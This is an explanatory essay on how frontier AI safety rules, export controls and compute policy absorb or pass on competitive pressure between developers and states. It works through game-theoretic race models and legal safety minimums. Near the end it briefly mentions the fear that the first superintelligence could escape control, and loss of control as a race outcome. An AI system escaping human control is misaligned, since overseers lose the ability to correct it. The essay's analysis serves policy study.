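# How national AI regulation passes on or absorbs competitive pressure in AI races

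## Competitive pressure and the national rules that meet it

An AI race is a contest in which companies, or the states that host them, try to develop more capable AI systems before their rivals do. Competitive pressure is the incentive to move faster or spend less on safety because a rival might get ahead. It is strongest for frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai some months behind. Governments regulate these companies for many reasons, including child safety and electricity prices. Whatever its purpose, a rule may also change how a developer responds when a competitor speeds up. Some rules keep safety work in place, while others leave it exposed to competitive pressure or shift the burden to another company or country.

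In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to score 24 AI risks over three anonymous rounds, in which the experts could read one another's reasons and revise their scores. "Competitive dynamics", meaning a race among developers or states that makes the release of unsafe systems more likely, tied with dangerous capabilities for the highest average severity. The experts put the chance of it causing a catastrophe (something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses) by late 2030 at 16.6% if companies and governments carry on as they are. With "pragmatic mitigations" in place, their estimate fell by more than a third, to between 5% and 10%. These are averages of opinion, as Saeri and colleagues stress, and the drop cannot be credited to any one law.

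### Three contests

People who talk about "the AI race" usually conflate competition between developers in one country, between developers in different countries, and between states. The stakes and the reach of national law differ in each.

OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers and researchers under the same government. Each fears losing revenue and the prestige of having the best model. The prestige, at least, is short-lived. Epoch AI, a research institute that combines more than 50 benchmarks into one index of capability, counted 17 models that took the top spot between February 2024 and June 2026. The median model held it for about seven weeks, whereas GPT-4 had held it for 352 days from March 2023. The count somewhat overstates how often the lead passes between companies, because Epoch AI treats any rise in the index as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error.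 Some models also lost the lead to another model from the same company, as OpenAI's o1-mini did to o1. National law has its best chance of limiting competitive pressure in this contest, because a single statute can bind every competitor.

Companies in different countries can compete for the same customers under different national rules. Z.ai and Anthropic, for example, can court the same bank in Brazil while each answers to a different government at home. The American company fears losing foreign customers and having to lower its prices, because many Chinese developers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judged that two of these, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding tasks that drove Anthropic's annualised revenue past $65 billion. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026),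 in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, an opinion piece against American controls, point to OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many different models. Chinese open-weight models had under 2% of its traffic in late 2024 and about 61% of usage among its top models in 2026. That overstates their share of the whole market, since OpenRouter does not record purchases made directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, but the upward trend is hard to dispute.

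Open-weight models still trail closed ones. Epoch AI put the best open models four months behind the best closed models on average between January and May 2026, or six months if the open model must outscore the closed one rather than come statistically close. Using a different index, Raschka (2026) found in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the open-weight leader on 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. On cyber tasks, the UK's AI Security Institute measured a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025 (reported in Import AI, 2026). The general indexes probably understate the lag. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, Epoch AI notes, and closed developers sometimes hold back their strongest systems. Even so, four months is only long enough for the lead to change two or three times.

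States fear other things. Officials in Washington worry about an adversary with better cyberweapons and about losing the economic gains from AI. The Chinese government worries about depending on foreign suppliers. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, it discouraged Chinese developers from buying Nvidia's H200 chip, which outperforms the domestic chips available to them, to steer demand to Chinese chipmakers. A government that cared only about having the best model soonest would not have done this. Smaller states fear that someone else will cut off their access to AI. Singapore now builds its national model on Qwen, an open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba.

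Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has written that any slowdown among democracies will be "limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes". By that logic, the United States has some months it could use for caution. But when Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. Qian concludes that the obstacle to slowing down is more psychological than technical, because Americans take China's electricity supply, engineers or ambitious policy documents as proof that it is about to catch up, regardless of benchmark results.

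Conversations on one trip are weak evidence, and some of the worry is reasonable because the size of the lag depends so much on how it is measured. Still, developers and officials react to where they think their rival is, so a policy that widens the measured lead may leave competitive pressure about the same.

### Transmitting and absorbing

When a rival suddenly speeds up, a developer will probably reduce its safety effort (the money, computing power and time it spends on making a system safe instead of more capable). Comparing the reduction without a given rule, D₀, to the reduction with it, D₁, shows whether the rule passes on or absorbs competitive pressure.

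A rule absorbs pressure when D₁ is smaller than D₀. It transmits pressure when D₁ is still above zero, or when the burden moves to someone else. When D₀ is positive, the rule absorbs a share equal to 1 − D₁/D₀.

Suppose a developer plans ten weeks of safety testing before a release, and then a competitor announces a launch date. With no law, the developer cuts testing to four weeks, so D₀ is six. If a law requires at least seven weeks, the developer cuts testing only to seven, so D₁ is three. The law has absorbed half of the pressure and transmitted the other half, which shows that one rule can do both.

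Comparing only how far safety effort falls can mislead, because the level before the shock also matters. Suppose the law instead adds a two-week government review to whatever testing the developer chooses to do. When the rival speeds up, the total falls from twelve weeks to six. That is better than falling from ten to four without the law, but the drop is still six weeks, so the law has absorbed none of the pressure. Or suppose the developer treats the seven-week minimum as a target and cuts testing to seven weeks on the day the law takes effect. When the rival speeds up later, the developer can cut no further, so the law appears to absorb all the pressure even though three weeks of testing have already been lost.

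D₁ can also exceed D₀. This might happen if a rule slows one developer but does not bind its rival, and the slowed developer makes up the time by dropping safety work that the rule does not require. The outcome therefore depends heavily on a rule's coverage, meaning which developers and models it binds.

Nobody can observe the same developer at the same moment with and without a rule, so D₀ is always an estimate from a mathematical model, a laboratory game, or a comparison across firms or years. Even D₁ is hard to measure, because developers publish little about what they spend on safety.

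### Where the burden can go

A rule can do well on this test for domestic developers and still shift the burden to others, such as foreign users. An export control is a legal limit on sending goods, software or access to foreign countries or foreign persons. It may slow foreign rivals and so give domestic developers less reason to cut corners, but it leaves foreign customers with worse access. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models from everyone, including Americans. The department later reversed its decision on Fable 5, but by then foreign customers had learned that they could lose access suddenly.

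Smaller firms can end up with the burden too. Writing a safety policy and hiring people to keep it up to date costs a company of fifty a far larger share of its budget than a company of five thousand. Legislators can spare small companies by applying the rules only above a threshold. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS of nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks, found that American bills often cover only models that took a very large amount of computing power to train, or developers above a certain cost or revenue. The European Union sets its threshold lower and lets regulators designate smaller models as well. A high threshold protects small developers but exempts some of the frontier developers' competitors from the rules.

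Competitive pressure may also reach lawmakers, because those who fear losing the race have a reason to try to overturn a statute that stops a developer from cutting its safety work. The Trump administration, whose stated aim is to prevail over China in AI, created a task force in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court. CSIS describes the administration's wider plan as a light national law that would displace the state ones. Someone who measured only what happens inside the developer would overlook the risk that a court or Congress removes a state law that has been absorbing the pressure well.

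### Adjustment cost

Adjustment cost is the money, time or markets that a firm, a user or a state loses in adapting to a rule or to a rival's move. American chip controls have recently produced clear cases of the first two. As Tom's Hardware reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* in late November 2026, DeepSeek is rewriting its software to run on Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's, which takes engineers' time and therefore costs money. Zhipu AI, the company behind Z.ai, has reportedly delayed its releases because it can get fewer advanced chips. The plainest case of a lost market is an American developer whose foreign customers switch to an open-weight model after a ban and do not come back.

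Firms can trade one regulatory burden for another. A developer facing a slow review, for example, can hire more people to prepare for it, which shortens the delay but raises its wage bill. In a race, delay is often the burden that developers most want to avoid. The harm from a delay depends as much on whether rivals face the same review as on how long the review takes. If a typical leader stays on top for seven weeks, a four-week review that its rivals do not face uses up more than half of that time. If every rival faces the same four weeks, the order among them need not change, and the delay puts developers at almost no competitive disadvantage.

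A high adjustment cost does not show that a rule transmits competitive pressure, because such a rule can still hold safety effort steady. A rule with a low adjustment cost can let all of the pressure through.

### Three families of rules

Three kinds of national rules affect the AI race most directly. Frontier safety rules govern developers' own decisions about testing and release. CSIS found that most of these rules require developers to write and publish a safety policy, and to assess and reduce the risks of their models. Export controls limit what rivals can buy or use. Compute policy affects the computing power (compute) that all developers need to train and run models.

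| Family | What the rules do | Example and status |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier safety rules | Set duties for how developers test, document and release their most capable models | California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 |
| Export controls | Limit what foreign rivals can buy, rent or use | US controls on advanced chips, in force; by November 2026 the Commerce Department had tightened the rules for data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies |
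| Compute policy | Changes who gets computing power, where and at what price | China's "east-data-west-compute" programme, through which the state steers where data centres go; in operation as of July 2026 |

The Californian and Chinese entries are based on the comparison of regions that Graylin and Rosenwasser published in July, and the entry on chips is based on Tom's Hardware. Some rules fit more than one family. A limit on renting chips abroad is legally an export control, but it also works as compute policy because it changes who can use existing machines. Tom's Hardware reports that data centres in Asia now have spare computing power while Chinese developers are short of it.

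## How a race lowers spending on safety

A developer with a rival still has reasons to be careful. If its model causes a disaster, it can expect lawsuits and lost customers, and its own staff would live through the disaster with everyone else. Economists and philosophers have used game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to work out when the fear of losing the race outweighs these reasons. Their models also give a rough idea of D₀, how far safety effort falls without a rule.

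### A race with one winner

Much of the later work starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability c between 0 and some maximum μ, then picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

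A team receives 1 if its own system works, 1 − e if another team's system works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Capabilities range up to a maximum, μ, and a larger μ means that ability counts for more compared with cutting corners. Dropping every precaution adds only one point to a team's score, so it seldom changes the winner when μ is large.

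If no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, all teams choose the same safety level s and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than watching a rival win, so this raises its expected payoff by εse/μ. The cut also lowers its expected payoff by ε/n, because the team might have won anyway and its system is now less safe. The two effects balance at s = μ/(en), or at full safety if that number is above 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Adding teams lowers s because each team is less likely to win, so it has less to fear from its own unsafe system.

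When everyone's capability is public, the leader only has to watch the runner-up. With a lead of Δ, it can set its safety as high as Δ/e before the runner-up finds it worthwhile to drop precautions and overtake. At e = 1, a leader that is 0.6 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.6. If the runner-up closes the gap to 0.4, the leader lowers its safety to 0.4, so D₀ is 0.2 and safety falls by as much as the runner-up gains.

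The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to the case μ = 2 and gives the chance of a disaster.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, more teams and more enmity between them raise the risk. Knowing more about one another's capability usually does too, though public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when capability matters little and enmity is low. The teams never learn about one another's precautions, so the model doesn't show whether a developer would relax on learning that its rival was being careful. The finding about knowledge is therefore not a clear argument against laws that make developers publish their test results.

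Adding teams can also lower the risk of disaster. If each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take the risks, and a weak team rarely wins against many rivals. At μ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams and building trust between them. That advice depends on quantities like μ and e (enmity), which have no obvious counterpart in a company's accounts. They also cap enmity at 1, the level at which losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. The cap may not matter much when the players are companies, but it becomes important when they are states.

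### Splitting one budget

Safety costs a team nothing in that model except its place in the race. A simpler example, the author's own and not taken from the literature, puts safety and performance in one budget. Two developers each have one unit of money and computing power, which they split between safety s and performance p = 1 − s. Each wins with probability equal to its share of total performance. The prize is worth 1 if the winner's system is safe, which has probability s, and nothing otherwise. Developer 1 therefore expects

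p₁/(p₁ + p₂) × (1 − p₁).

Suppose both begin cautiously at s = 0.9. Each wins half the time and expects 0.45. If one of them drops to 0.77, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 70% and its expected prize to 0.54, even though its system is now less safe. The other developer has the same reason to cut. To find where this stops, set the derivative of the expression above with respect to p₁ to zero:

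(1 − 2p₁)(p₁ + p₂) = p₁(1 − p₁).

The developers are identical, so p₁ = p₂ = p, and the condition becomes 2(1 − 2p) = 1 − p. That gives p = 1/3 and s = 2/3. Each developer's expected payoff is now 1/3, less than the 0.45 each would have had if both had stayed careful.

With n developers, the same steps give s = n/(2n − 1). Five developers each choose 5/9, and safety stays above one half however many join, because an unsafe system earns nothing. A developer with no rival wins with any performance above zero, so it can choose nearly 1. The first rival causes most of the loss in safety, since the chance that the winning system is unsafe rises from almost zero with one developer to 33% with two, but only to 44% with five. Merging five companies into two would recover only a quarter of the safety lost to competition.

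D₀ is much smaller than in the public-information race. If one developer puts its whole unit into performance, the other's best reply is to cut its safety spending from 0.67 to 0.59, a fall of 0.08. The direction of this effect agrees with Armstrong and colleagues' result, but its size depends heavily on the rule that determines the winner. A legal safety minimum or a change in the price of computing power would also affect the developers' choices.

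### Releasing early and waiting too long

A developer under pressure often has to decide when to release a system without yet being sure it is safe. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model this choice in *AI Safety and Competition*, using two firms and two periods. Each firm can release in the first period, or spend that period on beta testing (trials before public release) and decide afterwards. A safe system earns a profit of 1 per period, or half that if the firms share the market. An unsafe system causes harm, for which the firm pays liability L per period, also halved if the firms share the market. Release reveals whether a system is safe, and a firm can then withdraw an unsafe one.

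Three features drive the results:

- **First-mover advantage.** A firm that releases alone and proves safe keeps a share k of the market, more than half, when its rival arrives in the second period.
- **Correlated risks.** The two systems rest on similar methods, so if one is unsafe the other is more likely to be unsafe as well.
- **Imperfect tests.** A beta test catches an unsafe system with some probability and never raises a false alarm.

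In an example with perfect tests, each system has a 55% chance of being unsafe, L is 1, and both periods have equal weight. Early release then loses 0.10 on average (0.45 − 0.55), while waiting would reveal the same information without this loss. Two firms that cared only about their joint profit would both wait. But a firm that goes first gains (k − 1/2) times the chance that both systems are safe, and that chance is 33% when the correlation between the systems' safety is moderate.

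If the first mover keeps 90% of the market, that gain is 0.13, which exceeds the loss of 0.10. Each firm therefore releases early whatever the other does, and Choi and colleagues call the result a race to the bottom. If the first mover keeps only 60%, the gain is 0.03 and both firms wait.

At 70%, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. The gain is 0.065, too little to justify releasing alone. But a firm that expects its rival to release would share the market and bear only half of the expected loss, or 0.05, which makes releasing worthwhile. Both firms waiting and both firms releasing are therefore equilibria, although each firm would earn more if both waited. This is the race driven by fear of missing out, and it can happen even if neither firm is greedy or reckless, as long as each is convinced that the other will release.

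A higher correlation between the safety of the firms' systems makes a race more likely in this setting. If the systems tend to be safe together, a firm that waits will more often face a successful rival, so a head start is more valuable.

When safety tests are poor, competition can instead lead firms to delay release. Releasing a system becomes the best way to find out whether it is safe. If two firms' systems are alike, both learn from either one's release, so each would prefer the other to go first. Even when the systems' risks are unrelated, a firm may wait because its rival might fail and leave it the whole market.

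Choi and colleagues find that these forces produce three regimes as the chance of an unsafe system rises. With L equal to 1, equal weight on both periods and a first mover that keeps 75% of the market, their formulas put the boundaries as follows:

| Chance that a system is unsafe | Regime | What can happen |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | Race to the bottom | Both firms release early when their joint profit would be higher if both waited |
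| 60% to 73% | Insufficient entry | One firm or neither releases early when joint profit would be higher if both did |
| Above 73% | No distortion | Both wait, as they would if they cooperated |

In the top two rows, the problem arises only for some combinations of test accuracy and correlation, and a race driven by fear of missing out can still occur in the middle row. The probabilities look high because liability is only as large as profit. If liability were nine times profit, early release would lose money on average once the chance of harm passed 10%.

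"Insufficient" also means insufficient for the firms. If an unsafe system would do enough damage to society, and the two periods count about equally, everyone else is best off when no firm releases early. A firm that waits to learn from its rival's mistakes then benefits the public.

Liability fixes part of the problem. A single firm releases a system at the best time for society when its liability, L, equals D/(1 + C), where D is the total harm and C is consumers' benefit per unit of profit. If the harm is 100 and consumers gain 4 for each 1 of profit, the right liability is 20. Charging the full 100 would lead a firm to hold back systems worth releasing, because it bears all of the harm but collects only a fifth of the benefit.

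With two firms, the same formula aligns their joint interest with society's, but each can still gain by releasing before the other. Larger penalties can remove that gain. In the example with perfect tests, raising L from 1 to 1.5 would make early release so costly that no market share could make up for it. But a company cannot pay more than it owns, so liability is weakest against the largest disasters. Choi and colleagues conclude that direct rules on release, such as the EU's AI Act, may also be needed.

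They also recommend public support for open-weight models, to reduce the advantage of going first. Such models could also add teams to the race, which Armstrong and colleagues found usually raises the risk. But open-weight models still trail closed ones, so for now they probably reduce the leader's gains more than they add contenders for the lead.

The size of the prize is uncertain. Leading models are quickly overtaken, which suggests that it is small. But Choi and colleagues point out that customers who have built their work around one system find it hard to switch, and that a lab with a better internal model can use it to develop the next one faster. They acknowledge that their own model of the race leaves out spending on safety, so it can explain why a developer cuts a test short but not why it hires fewer safety researchers.

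### Do states face a prisoner's dilemma?

People who oppose slowing down AI often claim that states are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. If they are right, a government that tightens its rules loses its lead, and each party to a treaty would gain by breaking it.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) worked out when the claim holds in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the American research organisation RAND. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. In their model, each of two countries chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that takes resources away from reducing risk. The country that reaches AGI first receives a payoff of A, and the other receives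 B. If one country accelerates and the other keeps to the baseline, the slower country comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose an amount c.

Accelerating against a cautious rival therefore raises a country's expected reward by (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this gain is more than the cost c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less, they are in a coordination game, where mutual caution and mutual acceleration are each stable once both countries expect it. With A = 10, B = 4 and x = 0.3, the gain is 1.2, so the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if c is 1 and a coordination game if c is 2.

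*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a similar switch, but restraint there means that nobody builds superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). Mutual restraint becomes stable once the probability of doom exceeds W/(W + |D|), where W is the value of winning and |D| is the badness of doom. This threshold is 10% if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 50% if the two are equally large. One reader objected that a leader who expects superintelligence to save him from ageing might value winning about as much as he fears doom.

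*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual case for racing undermines itself. That case assumes that a state races because it believes superintelligence would bring decisive military power and because it puts survival first. The same assumptions imply that a race is likely to end in great-power war or loss of control, so a rational state should prefer restraint if it can trust its rival.

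*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, is the most detailed challenge. Two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence. In the paper's model, a state that races accepts a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, while a state that pauses accepts none. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W (where W is now the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1), and a catastrophe is worth −C. Unlike in Armstrong and colleagues' model, C can exceed 1, so a state can fear catastrophe more than defeat.

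Suppose two states are equally capable, the loser gets nothing (W = 1), and technological uncertainty is at the lower of the two levels the preprint illustrates. If both pause, each expects a payoff of 0.5. A state that races against a pausing rival raises its chance of winning to 82%, so it expects 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C), which is less than 0.5 once C passes about 1.6. Below 1.6, both states race, which Roussel and colleagues call "Preemption". Between 1.6 and 8.9, each will pause if it expects the other to ("Trust"). Above 8.9, each pauses even if the other races ("Safe Harmony").

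A large lead creates a fourth world, "Subversion", in which the front-runner pauses and the laggard races. If the front-runner would win 88% of the time when both behave alike, it will match a pause at any value of C, since it expects to win anyway. The laggard can raise its chances from 12% to 38% by racing while the front-runner pauses, so it will pause only if C is at least 3.6. The American lead over China may therefore make it easier for Washington to slow down and harder to persuade Beijing to do the same.

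In this model, a "moratorium" is a mutual slowdown, and one state still wins the race and gets superintelligence safely. If a moratorium meant that nobody built superintelligence, as in the forum post, pausing would be worth 0, and C would have to exceed 5.7 at the same 15% risk for pausing to be better than racing.

| Model | What restraint means | When mutual restraint is stable |
|---|---|---|
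| Abraham and colleagues | Developing AGI at the baseline pace | c is greater than (0.5 − x)(A − B) |
| *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* | Nobody builds superintelligence | The probability of doom is greater than W/(W + \|D\|) |
| Roussel and colleagues | Developing superintelligence with full precautions | C is at least 1.6, for equal states in the case above |

The dispute depends mostly on how bad a catastrophe is compared with winning, and how likely racing makes it. In two of the models, it also depends on how much a sprint improves the odds of winning and how little the loser gets. The models differ, too, on whether one state's restraint reduces the danger. In Abraham and colleagues' model, both countries suffer the full harm as soon as either accelerates, so a country gains nothing by being careful alone. In Roussel and colleagues' model, only the winner's precautions affect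 the danger, and a careful state might win. Their model, unlike Abraham and colleagues', can therefore produce cases where a state pauses while its rival races.

On these numbers, the prisoner's dilemma fits governments that think catastrophe is very unlikely, or not much worse than losing the race. It fits poorly for anyone who puts the risk at 10% or more, as Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have, and who considers human extinction many times worse than coming second. It is harder to establish what governments believe. Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, opinion polls and new government safety institutes as signs that the perceived harm from a catastrophe is rising. But Choi and colleagues note that the current American administration's AI plan makes it a priority to "remove red tape and burdensome regulation". Roussel and colleagues also concede that elections may reward leaders for short-term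 gains that a state with a single set of interests would forgo.

Even in a coordination game rather than a prisoner's dilemma, a state will still accelerate if it expects its rival to. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also for RAND, Root (2026) finds that shared risks which build up over time could create the conditions for cooperation. Abraham and colleagues reach a similar result when the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives. If AGI is unlikely in any one round, the threat of permanent acceleration can keep both countries at the baseline, provided that mutual caution is better for them than mutual acceleration in the rounds before AGI. The threat works only if each country can detect cheating, so Abraham and colleagues regard verification as essential. Without it, the belief Qian encountered in Washington that China is always about to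 catch up could be enough to keep both countries racing.

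## Legal safety minimums: when they absorb pressure, leak or backfire

In the two-developer example, competition cut safety spending from 90% of each developer's budget to 67%. A safety minimum, meaning a level of safety effort or performance that the law requires of every covered developer, can prevent this. Suppose the law sets the minimum at 90% and covers both developers. Dropping to 77% would make a developer more likely to win, but it would be illegal. If both obey, each has an expected payoff of 0.45, compared with 0.33 in the unregulated race. Neither can get ahead by neglecting safety, so they have to compete on how well they use the rest of their budgets.

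A legal safety minimum works only if cheating is unprofitable. A developer whose rival obeys can gain at most about 9% of the prize's value by cheating. If the regulator catches one cheat in four, the fine has to exceed 35% of that value to deter cheating. When the prize is the lead in frontier AI, that could be an enormous sum.

A developer can also meet a legal minimum without spending more on safety. Suppose it spends 0.67 on safety, split equally between tests that a regulator can inspect and research that nobody audits. If the law requires it to spend at least 0.5 on tests, it may just move money from the research to the tests, leaving the total at 0.67.

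### A rival outside the law

Now suppose that one of the two developers is foreign and runs flat out. It puts 0.8 of its budget into performance and 0.2 into safety, whatever the home developer does. The condition for the home developer's best reply, from the unregulated example, rearranges to

p₁ = √(p₂² + p₂) − p₂.

With p₂ = 0.8 this gives 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so the home developer chooses s = 0.6. It wins a third of the time, and the chance of a safe outcome is 1/3 × 0.6 + 2/3 × 0.2 = 0.333.

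If the home government imposes a safety minimum of 0.7 on its own developer, that developer no longer cuts its safety spending when the rival speeds up. The rule therefore absorbs all of the pressure, as measured by comparing D₁ with D₀. But the pressure leaks to the reckless rival, which the law doesn't cover. The home developer's chance of winning falls from 33% to 27% and the rival wins more often, so the chance of a safe outcome barely moves, from 0.333 to 0.336.

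A home-only minimum above 0.73 is worse than having no rule. At 0.9, the home developer is very careful but wins only 11% of the time, and the chance of a safe outcome falls to 0.278. The home government acting alone does best with a minimum of about 0.67, which gives a 0.337 chance of a safe outcome.

The result changes when the minimum covers both developers. A minimum of 0.7 then gives a 0.7 chance of a safe outcome. Even a minimum of 0.5, which is less than the home developer would spend on safety anyway, raises the chance to 0.557. It forces the rival to increase its spending from 0.2. Because this slows the rival, the home developer spends 0.63 instead of 0.6. The minimum absorbs about half of the competitive pressure on the home developer.

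| Rule | Rival's behaviour | Home safety | Rival's safety | Home developer wins | Chance of a safe outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Flat out | 0.60 | 0.20 | 33% | 0.333 |
| 0.7, home only | Flat out | 0.70 | 0.20 | 27% | 0.336 |
| 0.9, home only | Flat out | 0.90 | 0.20 | 11% | 0.278 |
| 0.5 on both | As fast as the law allows | 0.63 | 0.50 | 42% | 0.557 |
| 0.7 on both | As fast as the law allows | 0.70 | 0.70 | 50% | 0.700 |
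| None | Responds in its own interest | 0.67 | 0.67 | 50% | 0.667 |
| 0.9, home only | Responds in its own interest | 0.90 | 0.77 | 30% | 0.808 |

Opponents of strict rules usually worry about a rival that races flat out. *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, argues that Western companies divert engineers and capital into compliance while China's state-backed competitors "operate under no comparable burden at home". It criticises digital regulation in general and singles out the EU's Digital Markets Act, which puts special duties on companies that the EU designates as "gatekeepers". ITIF says the designations favour Chinese platforms in Europe. If so, pressure leaks because the list of covered companies omits those platforms, and the EU could fix this by adding them. A government can apply a safety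 minimum to every company that sells in its territory, but it can't easily reach a rival that sells only elsewhere.

The home developer might also move abroad. The article *AI regulation* treats rule-making as a game in which a company may comply, evade the rule or leave the country. In the example, a home developer under a minimum of 0.9 expects only 0.10 of the prize against the flat-out rival. If it moved to a country without a minimum, it could choose 0.6 again and expect 0.20. Under a minimum of 0.7 it already expects 0.19, so the incentive to leave grows much faster than the minimum, from a gain of about 0.01 to one of 0.10.

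### Does the rival respond?

A rival that races at full speed whatever its opponent does isn't acting in its own interest. An unsafe win is worth nothing to it, so against a home developer at 0.6, it would expect to gain more of the prize by spending more on safety. Suppose instead that the rival chooses the best response to whatever the home developer does.

A home-only minimum of 0.9 now leads the rival to raise its own safety from 0.67 to 0.77. Because its opponent has become slower, the rival can win often enough with less performance and put more effort into safety. The chance of a safe outcome rises from 0.667 to 0.81, whereas the same law did harm against the flat-out rival.

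This puts the home developer at a disadvantage. Its expected prize falls from 0.33 to 0.27, while the rival's rises from 0.33 to 0.54. A government that wanted a safe outcome above all might accept that trade-off, but it would have to defend a law that helps a foreign competitor.

The case for acting alone therefore depends on whether the rival responds, which the example cannot show. A company that wants to sell a working product has reason to relax when its competitor slows down, but one whose government has told it to catch up by a certain date may not. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that can deploy a technology before learning how to make it less risky. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard holds back unless it catches up with the leader. This is encouraging for a leader that is well ahead. But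 a strict minimum at home could let the laggard catch up, so the size of the lead matters even if the rival is cautious today.

*Competitively Irresponsible* (2025) gives another reason to think that developers' choices are linked. In its model, players decide how tightly to restrict a technology that could cause a disaster, then use it to compete with one another. In every equilibrium where nobody chooses at random, they all choose the same level of restriction, even when some care more about winning than others, so a developer that would like to be more careful than its rivals ends up no more careful. It doesn't follow that rivals would tighten their restrictions to match a legal minimum that binds only one developer.

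The answer also depends on who can cause the disaster. In the example only the winner can, so slowing a careful developer makes a careless one more likely to win and cause it. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) uses the same formula for the chance of winning, but in its main version every developer can cause a disaster, whether it wins or not. The chance of no disaster is then the product of each developer's chance of not causing one. If that chance is 0.2 for the flat-out rival, a legal minimum that raises the home developer's from 0.6 to 0.9 raises the overall chance of no disaster from 0.12 to 0.18. On this assumption, a home-only minimum always helps as long as the rival doesn't become less careful in response. The assumption seems to fit harms such as cyberattacks, which criminals could carry out with any capable model, not just the leading one. The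 winner-only assumption fits the fear that the first superintelligence will escape control.

Leaks can also occur within one country when a law exempts some developers. Suppose three equal developers compete and a safety minimum of 0.9 covers only two. Without the law, all three would choose a safety level of 0.6. Under the law, the exempt developer chooses 0.71 and wins 59% of the time, and the chance of a safe outcome rises from 0.6 to 0.79. The rule is still well worth having, but it makes the exempt developer the favourite, so a threshold meant to spare companies far from the frontier has to move as they approach the frontier. In practice, exempt companies usually have smaller budgets, which makes both the leak and the distortion smaller than in this example.

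### Minimums along the supply chain

Several companies may work on a product before it reaches the public. For instance, a hospital's screening tool might run on a general-purpose model that a medical software company has adapted. Lawmakers can set a safety minimum for the producer of the general model, the company that adapts it, or both.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) found that a weak safety minimum imposed only on the specialist can make the final product less safe. In the paper's model, the producer and the specialist first agree how to share the revenue. The producer then sets the technology's initial level of safety, and the specialist decides how much to add. The model measures safety as a score with no upper limit, not as a probability.

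In the simplest case, revenue equals the final safety score, and each company pays the square of the safety it adds. Suppose the companies split the revenue equally. Without a law, the producer raises safety to 0.25 and the specialist adds another 0.25, for a total of 0.5. Each company receives 0.25 and pays about 0.06, for a profit of about 0.19.

Now a regulator requires the specialist to deliver at least 0.49. The producer can stop working on safety, because it knows that the specialist must make up the gap or leave the market. The specialist does all the work, pays 0.240 and receives 0.245, so it barely breaks even, while the producer collects 0.245 at no cost. Safety has fallen from 0.5 to 0.49.

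A loss of 0.01 is trivial, but by Laufer and colleagues' formulas, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety under an equal split. One set just above 0.375 would reduce the product's safety by a quarter. They prove that some weak minimum backfires under any division of revenue that gives both companies a share. The range of harmful minimums is wider when the producer takes a larger share. A minimum at or above the unregulated level of 0.5 cannot lower safety in this version of the model, though it may still leave the specialist with almost nothing.

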